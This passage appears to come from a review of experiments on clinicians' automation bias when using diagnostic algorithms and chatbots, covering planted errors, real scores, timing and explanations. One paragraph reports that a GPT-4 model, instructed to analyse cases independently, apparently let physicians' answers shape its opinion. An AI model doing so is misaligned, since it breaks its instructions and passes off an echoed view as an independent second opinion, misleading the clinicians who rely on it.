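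Readers may find a missing mark harder to overrule than a false one, because they have to search the whole image to find what the program missed. With a false mark, an expert can examine the outlined spot and reject it. A missing mark also fits what readers already expect, since nearly all women who attend screening are healthy.

### Tumour-cell estimates on either side of a threshold

Most of these tasks ask for a category, but Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. This let them measure both how far an estimate moved and whether the move mattered. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They trained a working algorithm on one set of breast cancer images and used it on images from three collections,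 without planting any errors. The algorithm was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The experts made 560 estimates with the algorithm's help. In 67, they switched from their own earlier answer about the threshold to the algorithm's. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The 38 wrong switches, known as negative consultations, make up 7% of all the estimates, within the range of 6% to 11% in Goddard's review.

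The experts' estimates nevertheless improved on average. Their average distance from the true figure fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with one. An algorithm can therefore bring most estimates closer to the truth and still move more of them to the wrong side of a threshold than to the right side. If the true figure is 27%, an expert who moves from 40% to 24% becomes much more accurate but reaches the wrong decision about the test.

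Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the algorithm. Pathologists disagree widely about tumour-cell percentages, and an expert who looks at a borderline image again two weeks later may well give an estimate on the other side of 25%. As in Nottingham, nobody repeated the task without help, so there is no estimate of how many answers would have changed by chance. But the 7% is a share of all the estimates, so it understates the risk when an expert begins with the right answer and the algorithm has the wrong one.

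Rosbach and colleagues also observed that the experts seldom accepted an estimate that contradicted their view of the threshold, whether or not the algorithm was correct. As a result, they avoided some of the algorithm's errors but missed some chances to correct their own.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

A physician who consults a chatbot about a diagnosis has to judge its argument as well as its answer. Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians handle bad advice of this kind in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers.

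Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional reference sources. Half the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

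Three physicians blinded to group assignment scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

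These averages understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on three of the vignettes. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss on those was about 28 points. The loss would be larger among physicians who read the faulty recommendation.

The trial in Pakistan compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without a chatbot, so the gap combines the harm from the errors with the loss of any benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another trial, in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. If good advice adds as little as it did there, most of the gap in Pakistan was harm, but the two trials used different models and cases, so the comparison is only suggestive. The second trial also shows under-reliance, since physicians gained almost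 nothing from access to a model that far outscored them.

Qazi and colleagues also did not include untrained physicians. Their result shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to automation bias, but the training may still have reduced the number of errors. The same group later tested warning cues on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

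### Experience and confidence

More experienced clinicians deferred less to wrong advice in nearly all of these experiments. As in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years of practice moved less towards the algorithm's advice. They measured reliance using a version of the weight on advice that always lies between 0 and 1, and the average was about 0.5. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, so the most experienced band scored about 0.18 below the least experienced.

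*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, measured the effects of correct and incorrect advice separately. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 percentage points among students and 13.4 among all participants, including students. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 among all participants. Experience reduced the harm but not the benefit. Goddard's earlier review also found inexperienced users more prone to automation bias, but reported that they gained most from decision support.

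Experts can defer less than novices without weighing advice any better. A novice's own reading is weaker evidence, so the novice should move further towards equally good advice. Even if both weighed advice perfectly, the novice would follow wrong suggestions more often. The X-ray study comes closer to showing better judgement, because its more experienced participants lost less from bad advice and gained just as much from good advice.

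Experience does not fully protect clinicians from wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, and the Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years in the job. Familiarity with a particular system may even increase the risk. Goddard cites a 2005 experiment by Bailey in which people who had used a system for longer monitored it less well. Hall quotes an editorial on the Nottingham study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who have grown used to a good program may overlook a decline in its performance after a software update. She recommends that hospitals regularly test their systems on local cases.

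The effect of confidence depends on when researchers measure it. Goddard describes a 2005 study by Dreiseitl in which physicians using software to assess skin lesions were more likely to accept its advice when they had been unsure of their own diagnosis. The pathology experts showed a weak version of the same pattern. Their reliance was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in their unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance.

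Confidence in the assisted estimate had the opposite relationship, with reliance 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence in the presence of an AI may increase dependence on it, but experts could also feel surer because their estimates have just moved close to the algorithm's. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when the algorithm was present. If agreement produces confidence, a hospital learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are after they have seen a score.

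### Time pressure and difficulty

Theories based on attention predict that people defer more when hurried, and the FDA assumes the same in its guidance, but the experimental evidence is weaker than this suggests. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. Average reliance on the algorithm rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but modest change. The number of wrong reversals did not rise, with 19 among the 280 estimates each with and without the countdown.

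In the 19 reversals under time pressure, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 in the 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, with so few cases and such wide variation between them, a difference of eight points could easily arise by chance.

A countdown may also not reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic. Pathologists usually feel hurried because slides are piling up, and they can spend longer on a worrying slide by hurrying through others, which a timer prevents. Rosbach and colleagues also cite two experiments outside medicine with conflicting results. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in one and reduced it in the other.

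The evidence on difficulty is also mixed. Goddard's review links complex tasks and heavy workloads to greater reliance on advice, but it includes a 2007 experiment by Xu in which people performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. Difficult cases give reviewers weaker evidence of their own, which is a good reason to rely on advice, but they can also prompt reviewers to take more care. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether reviewers have the time and information to check the advice, and few of these experiments varied difficulty and time separately.

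### How the artificial setting affects the results

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most clinics. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the test in the mammography studies of Dratsch and of Pesapane, 47% in Nottingham and half of the vignettes for one group in Pakistan. The total harm in these tests is therefore much greater than a clinic should expect. If software fails to flag one cancer in ten, and the missing flag lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on those cancers, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. Raising sensitivity by four points on the other 90% of cancers would more than offset that loss.

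Screening trials in which the software errs at its natural rate are more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. Because the trial tested the whole procedure, its results don't show how often radiologists followed a wrong score, but they make it unlikely that such errors cancelled the benefit.

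Frequent errors in an experiment probably make clinicians less likely to follow each wrong suggestion, because someone who notices several mistakes in an hour has reason to become suspicious. Goddard's review found that people monitor a system less well when it is highly but not perfectly reliable, as a good commercial program is. Clinicians may therefore follow a larger share of wrong scores at work than in an experiment, even though they see fewer of them.

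Planted errors also differ from natural ones because software and people often struggle with the same images, so many of the software's natural errors will fall on cases the reviewer would have got wrong anyway. In the early electrocardiogram studies, for example, clinicians without a computer interpretation had error rates of up to 70%. If researchers plant a wrong suggestion on an easy case, the reviewer has more correct answers to lose, and the advice may look more harmful than it would be in practice. However, strong contrary evidence makes a planted error easier to spot. The Nottingham study avoided invented errors, but its researchers deliberately chose cases the program had failed on for almost half the test.

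The high proportion of cancers creates a further distortion. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists in the experiment caught markedly more cancers, and raised markedly more false alarms, than the original screening staff had on the same women. Readers look harder, or recall women more readily, when they know that a test set contains many cancers. The 71% that Nottingham readers achieved alone may therefore be higher than they would manage in ordinary screening, which would exaggerate the loss when the program flagged nothing. But the lack of a flag is also more persuasive in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so a reader who spots something faint may be quicker to dismiss it.

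Small samples make every estimate imprecise, and the number of cases matters as much as the number of clinicians. The Nottingham result depends on 14 missed cancers and the chatbot result on three altered vignettes. A different 14 cancers, perhaps more conspicuous ones, might have produced a much smaller drop. Small studies can err in either direction, but journals are more likely to publish one if it finds a large effect, which would push the published average upwards. Goddard had too few studies to test for this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the recent evidence of harm as a signal that needs confirmation, because the evidence comes from single studies or from designs with serious gaps.

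Participants in an experiment might defer more to an algorithm because no patient suffers if they are careless. Goddard cites two studies in which holding people accountable for their decisions made them more vigilant and reduced automation bias. In a third, holding people accountable made no difference, but people who felt accountable made fewer errors. Clinicians may therefore be more careful at work, where they answer for real patients, than in an experiment. They may also be less careful at work, because phone calls and full waiting rooms distract them and they don't have researchers watching them.

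Participants also had less information than they would at work. The Swedish radiologists could not see a woman's earlier mammograms, which would have shown whether a suspicious patch was new, and the physicians in Pakistan could not examine or question the people in their vignettes. Such evidence gives a reviewer grounds to reject a wrong score, so experiments that leave it out probably overstate how often clinicians would follow wrong scores at work.

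## Experiments that show clinicians real scores together with other evidence

To test whether a working program helps clinicians on balance, researchers show them its real output and compare their judgements with and without it. Experiments with planted errors measure how clinicians respond to bad advice, but not this overall effect. In the main experiments with real output, clinicians' judgements moved towards the score, but they changed few decisions or gained little accuracy.

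### A chest X-ray experiment with four sets of information

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. They estimated the probability that each possible finding was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

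The radiologists worked with the X-ray alone, the X-ray and an AI's probabilities, the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Stanford researchers had trained the AI, CheXpert, on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image, so it lacked the information in the history. For example, an opaque patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough noted in the history makes pus from pneumonia more likely.

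The researchers used three designs, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

| Radiologists | What they did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 with each set of information | Nobody read the same patient with and without the AI |
| 33 | Read 60 patients four times, once with each set of information, at least two weeks apart | They might remember the AI's earlier output |
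| 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it | A second look could change an estimate by itself |

In the second design, radiologists moved their assessments towards an AI probability that was on the screen, but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session, so memory seems to have had little effect.

To decide who was right, the researchers had five chest specialists from Mount Sinai in New York read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They used a panel because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. A radiologist's error is the difference between their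 probability and the panel's answer, which is 100% for present and 0% for absent.

### No average gain from an AI that beat most of the readers

By the panel's standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it gave the patient with the finding the higher probability about 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's own estimate raised this to 88%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

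The radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's probabilities when they could see them, from an average of 21 percentage points away to about 17. But this did not reduce their average error, which was 22.6 points with the X-ray alone and 0.3 points higher with the AI. The uncertainty is small enough that an average reduction of more than about half a point is unlikely.

Clinical history reduced the average error by 0.9 points, or 4%, but made no detectable difference to the effect of the AI. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI.

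Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Offering randomly chosen participants a chance to win $120 for accurate answers did not significantly change their accuracy. The participants also disagreed with the panel on 19.4% of judgements, about as often as the radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients. Most participants did not distrust the AI either. They had seen its output for 50 example patients before they began, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate.

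### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The average effect is roughly zero because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Seeing the AI's probability estimate for a finding reduced radiologists' errors when the estimate was close to zero, but worsened their performance when it was in the middle of the range. Few cases had an estimate above 80%, so the effect there is uncertain.

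Radiologists who were unsure without the AI did better with it, while those who were confident that a finding was absent did worse.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist overlooked the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. In 25% of readings, the radiologist's estimate would still move in the right direction and not too far. The AI reduced the average error by 9.5 points in this group. In another 22.5%, the estimate would move in the wrong direction, and the AI increased the error by 4.2 points. In the remaining 52%, the estimate might move too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these effects add up to a net increase in error of about 0.2 points.

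Some of this variation could occur without any AI. A radiologist who gives a finding a 50% chance is 50 points from the panel's answer whichever way the panel decided, so a second look will usually bring the estimate closer. A correct estimate near zero can hardly improve but can get much worse. The researchers sorted readings by the unaided estimates that also served as the baseline, so ordinary inconsistency between two readings would make the AI look helpful to unsure radiologists and harmful to confident ones. The finding that middling AI probabilities did harm is more reliable, because it comes from sorting readings by the AI's probability, which was the same in both conditions.

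It is also hard to explain as simple caution. On average, radiologists revised their estimates downwards when the AI's number strongly indicated that a finding was absent, and they gained most clearly in those cases. They would never have revised downwards if fear of being sued had made them accept the AI's number only when it was higher than their own.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that radiologists both neglect the overlap and give the AI too little weight (0.26, against 0.88 for their own view). The evidence that they underweight the AI depends on taking their stated probabilities at face value, but people who say "80%" may be right only 60% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often the panel found the condition present, and then estimated the weights again, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The model in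 which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted better than its rivals, although all the models fitted less well than before. The radiologists may therefore have overstated their own certainty more than they undervalued the AI.

Under either reading, giving radiologists the AI's evidence did little good. Even where the AI improved their estimates, its own probability was more accurate than theirs. Where the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If missing an airspace opacity costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's output. This recommendation assumes that radiologists will keep weighing the evidence incorrectly,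 because a radiologist who weighed it correctly would use the AI in most of the cases they received.

### Which radiologists gain

In a *Nature Medicine* reanalysis, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) asked whether a hospital could predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. They used 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability, and measured error against the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict. Across all findings, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from reducing error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects could noticeably change how a radiologist's accuracy ranked among colleagues.

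Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict the benefit, separately or together. This is consistent with the finding that experienced clinicians follow fewer wrong suggestions, because they may also follow fewer right ones, in which case their overall gain could be the same as a novice's.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI either. Measuring unaided skill and improvement on the same cases can make it look as if they did, because a radiologist who happens to do badly without the AI will probably do better next time, with or without help. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring a gain of 0.36 points. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

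Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, converted the probabilities given by all 227 radiologists into yes-or-no answers. These agreed with the panel 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. He then compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than more accurate ones whose confidence was equally well matched to their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with better-matched confidence gained more.

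Both relationships are small. A difference of one standard deviation in radiologists' accuracy was associated with a difference of 0.69 percentage points in the gain, and a difference of one standard deviation in how well their confidence matched their accuracy was associated with 0.49 points. The second result is less certain, because it was not statistically significant in the two largest designs combined, or with a different measure of how well confidence matched accuracy. It is plausible, though, because someone who knows how often they are wrong has a better basis for deciding when to accept advice.

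The quality of the AI's prediction mattered much more than any trait of the reader. The table shows how radiologists' average error changed when they saw the AI, according to how far its probability was from the panel's:

| Distance between the AI and the panel | Change in radiologists' error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points worse |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points worse |
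| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points worse |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points worse |

The radiologists clearly had trouble recognising bad predictions. But the AI's worst errors were rare. The bottom row covers only 371 assessments, compared with 176,130 in the top row, so the last figure is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 9.4 to 24.3 points, and even the lower end would be substantial harm.

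The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists' errors grew by 3 to 5 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 60 points too high, but shrank by 2 to 3 points when it was too low by the same amount. One possible reason is that an AI probability can be below the panel's but above the radiologist's. If the panel's probability is 60%, the radiologist's 10% and the AI's 30%, a radiologist who moves towards the AI also gets closer to the panel.

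### General practitioners and a cancer risk score

A risk score can affect a GP's risk estimate and referral decision very differently. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports the referral decisions from the experiment in which 157 GPs estimated the risk of bowel cancer in 20 vignettes before and after seeing QCancer's figure. With each estimate, the GPs also rated how likely they were to make an urgent referral, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 5 (highly likely).

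The GPs changed their referral rating in 808 of 3,140 responses, or 26%. They reversed the decision in only 95, or 3%, with 48 reversals towards referral and 47 away from it. The estimates behind the 808 changes moved much further:

| Change in inclination to refer | Responses | First estimate | Algorithm's score | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards referral | 327 | 12.4% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
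| Away from referral | 481 | 22.6% | 3.5% | 7.6% |

All four of the GPs' average estimates are above 3%, the level of risk at which national guidance supports referral. A GP who lowers an estimate from 23% to 8% has deferred heavily to the algorithm but still has good reason to refer. The low rate of reversals therefore does not by itself show under-reliance.

The odds that GPs would change their rating were about three times as high when their first estimate was below the algorithm's as when it was above. Two GPs wrote that a high score could change their minds but a low one seldom did. This caution is reasonable if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral, but it limits how many referrals the algorithm can prevent. Kostopoulou and colleagues judged that around half of the vignettes did not need referral, but the GPs leaned towards referring in 68% of their final answers.

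Half of the GPs read a description of the algorithm, including its accuracy in a separate test and the fact that it was based on the records of 2.5 million patients. Ninety per cent of them said they would trust it. They rated the algorithm more favourably at the end than the other GPs did, but the researchers found no effect of the description on referral decisions.

After repeated exposure to the algorithm's scores, the GPs' unaided estimates were slightly closer to them, differing by an average of 17.3 points in the first session and 15.7 in the second, at least a day later. The GPs may have been learning how much each symptom matters, and several wrote that they had. But the study had no group that practised without seeing scores, so it is difficult to separate this learning from general familiarity with the task.

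The 2025 experiment with 200 GPs and nine vignettes produced similar results, although these GPs answered the referral question first and then chose a risk category instead of a number. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that the GPs left their referral answer unchanged 75% of the time and their risk category 65% of the time. When they changed their referral answer, they moved away from referral 268 times and towards it 176 times.

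The algorithm mostly helped undecided GPs make up their minds. The share of answers that matched the 3% threshold rose from 68.7% to 74.7% when "uncertain" was counted as a wrong answer. Among GPs who gave a definite answer both before and after seeing the score, the share rose only from 84.6% to 86.5%, which was not a statistically significant increase on the conventional test.

### Agreement with a panel or a calculator is not the truth

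The patients in the vignettes were hypothetical, so there was no true diagnosis to check GPs' answers against. In both GP experiments, an answer counted as appropriate if it matched what QCancer's score implied at the 3% threshold. A GP who copied the algorithm every time would have scored 100%, even if the algorithm was wrong about patients of that kind. The improvement therefore shows that GPs' answers moved towards what the algorithm implied, and it shows better care only to the extent that the algorithm and the threshold are right. GPs in the 2022 experiment were not told about the threshold, and only four of the 94 who left comments mentioned it.

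The chest X-ray experiment has a better standard, but it is still a standard of opinion. For more than a quarter of the judgements, the five specialists' average was too close to 50% to be statistically distinguishable from it. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with other standards, including the average view of the other participants. The table gives the change in average error compared with the X-ray alone, so negative numbers are improvements:

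| Standard | Adding the AI | Adding the history |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's yes-or-no verdict | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Panel's average probability | −0.6 points | −0.7 points |
| Other participants who saw the history | +0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +1.9 points | +0.3 points |

The AI's average effect is small by every standard, but its direction depends on the standard used, and the AI's rank among the radiologists changes even more. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the panel's verdict, but only 43% when the standard came from other participants who had seen the history. The second standard may favour the radiologists, because colleagues with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes. Even so, the 78% figure depends partly on which experts the researchers asked.

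Radiologists given the clinical history agreed more with the reference standard, but only when the people who set the standard had also seen the history. The history may well be valuable, since specialists who know a patient's symptoms are probably closer to the truth than those who do not. But some of the measured gain could come from giving both groups the same information.

### Why these clinicians seem to defer less

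These results differ greatly from those of the planted-error experiments, in which inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only a fifth of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. The radiologists chose a category, so they could accept or reject the suggestion but not move partway towards it. The GPs could adjust their estimates by any amount, and on average they moved slightly more than halfway to the algorithm's estimate, but they reversed only 3% of their decisions. They therefore seem much more deferential when judged by their estimates than by their decisions.

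A reader can also give advice too little weight and still follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 45% chance that a mammogram belongs in the higher of two categories, and software suggests that category with a likelihood ratio of 9. Full weight would raise the probability to 88%. A weight of 0.26 raises it only to 59%, but that is enough to change the answer. If the radiologist had started at 10%, the same weight would have raised the probability only to 16%. Readers who under-weight the advice can therefore still make many commission errors in an experiment with many close cases.

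How often the AI is badly wrong also matters. The AI in the chest X-ray experiment rarely was, but it did a lot of harm when it was. If 30% of its predictions had been more than 80 points out, as in the bottom row of the table of AI errors, and the rest had been good, the same responses would have made the radiologists' average error about 4.6 points worse. The comparison is rough, because a wrong mammogram category is not equivalent to an 80-point error, but it shows that one experiment can find serious harm and another none even if readers behave the same way in both.

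Averages also hide differences between radiologists. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved on the two main findings with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports even wider variation in a hospital system where nearly 400 radiologists used software to detect blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

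In those records, which cover more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Most participants in the experiments were new to the algorithm, so they might behave differently after two years of using it.

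## Experiments on when and how the score is shown

Hospitals can change how software presents its advice without changing the software itself. They can hide a score until the radiologist has reached a view, add an explanation, replace a percentage with a category or attach a warning. Most of these changes aim to stop reviewers from following wrong advice. But a change that makes reviewers resist all advice will also lead them to reject some correct advice, so the most useful experiments report results both for cases where the advice was correct and for cases where it was wrong.

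### Deciding before seeing the score

A radiologist who decides before seeing the software's opinion has to search the whole image and has an independent opinion to compare with the software's. Pesapane recommends this order to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as an easy defence against anchoring. But in the mammography experiment he led, radiologists followed about a third of the deliberately altered recommendations whether they saw them before or after deciding.

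*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared showing radiologists an AI's output before and after they recorded their own findings. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their findings, which they could then revise. The output included the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher.

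Those who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The table shows accuracy on the findings about which radiologists usually agree:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist decides first | 94% | 66% |

When reviewers decided before seeing the AI's output, their accuracy was four points higher where the AI was wrong and two points lower where it was right, though the study was too small to establish either difference. With differences of that size, deciding first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings.

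Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice seem to have resisted wrong advice mainly because they ignored advice in general. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They rated the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Changing an answer meant reopening finished work, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this effort discouraged them.

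The order in which physicians consulted the AI also made little difference to overall scores in a trial of diagnosis with a chatbot. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who consulted it first scored 85% on average. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

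The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group of physicians, so deferring to it would usually have raised a physician's score. The trial therefore could not test whether deciding first protects against bad advice. The second opinion may also not have been independent, because the transcripts suggested that the physician's answers influenced the AI, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. An AI's agreement is weaker evidence that a physician is right if the AI has already read the physician's answer.

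Studies differ on whether reviewers take longer when they decide before seeing the algorithm's output. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. Physicians in the chatbot trial took 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when they did not, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, found that reviewing the software's marks after a first reading added an average of 78 seconds per scan, while showing the marks from the start saved 11 seconds. Neither result was statistically significant.

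In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists took an average of 21 seconds per examination without AI and 13 seconds with it. Requiring a full unaided reading before each look at the AI would cancel that time saving, even if the second look were short. The extra time may be justified more by skill than by accuracy, because radiologists who read every scan themselves keep practising.

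### Explanations

An explanation could help a reviewer tell right advice from wrong. If software diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a pacemaker, the radiologist can see that something has gone wrong. But if the software highlights the correct patch of lung and mistakes fluid for pneumonia, the highlighting doesn't reveal the error.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI recommendations affect clinicians' diagnoses in a 2023 vignette study published in *JAMA*. Systematically biased recommendations made the diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models.

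A larger difference appeared between two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America publicised the experiment in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). In it, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came either with a box around the suspicious area or with similar images from earlier patients. The physicians' accuracy was as follows:

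| | Box around the area | Similar images |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box helped physicians use correct advice, and the researchers found no evidence that it changed their accuracy when the advice was wrong. It therefore looks worthwhile on average, though not as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Physicians also tended to trust advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was correct. The experiment did not test advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

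Heatmaps did much better in Pesapane's mammography experiment, where they made radiologists about half as likely to follow altered recommendations. Heatmaps helped the least experienced radiologists most, cutting their rate from 41.7% to 20.0% when the recommendation came first, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

Pesapane nevertheless warns trainees that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing, because it shows where the software found something but not why. His experiment may have made the heatmaps look more protective than they are. The researchers had altered the program's recommendations, but the heatmaps probably still reflected its original analysis, so a radiologist could notice a mismatch, such as a faint heatmap beside an alarming category. When software makes a real mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation are more likely to match because both come from the same faulty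 analysis. The radiologists also used heatmaps only in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Citations can have a similar effect on people reading a chatbot's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them a language model's answers and the sources it cited. Physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their response to the advice depended heavily on the citations:

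| Physician's view of the citations | Began wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | Began right, AI wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to take citations into account. In the disagreements counted here, the AI was right 84% of the time when the physician thought the citations supported its answer and 67% of the time otherwise. But physicians relied on the citations too much. They abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one, and they rejected the AI's correct answer in 33 of 50 cases where it seemed to lack support.

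Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to think the source supported it.

### Percentages, flags and recommendations

Flagging scores above a threshold can lead reviewers to treat nearly identical scores very differently. The red triangle appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Among the veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, 20% reported a finding when its confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% did so when it was between 60% and 65%. After adjusting for the general tendency to report more findings as confidence rose, Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump at the threshold of 24 percentage points in this group and 11 points among radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output.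 Both groups could see the exact confidence figure, so showing it did not cancel the flag's influence.

Reviewers may also misjudge how likely disease is after a yes-or-no result. If 0.5% of women at a screening clinic have cancer, and software flags every woman with cancer and 5% of those without it, a flagged woman has about a 9% chance of cancer. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists problems of this kind about computer-aided detection. The radiologists saw the rate of cancer, the program's error rates and its yes-or-no result, but no mammogram.

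Their estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average. They overestimated the risk even when a program that never missed a cancer had given a negative result, which meant the chance of cancer was zero. The rate of cancer among the women had no significant effect on the estimates.

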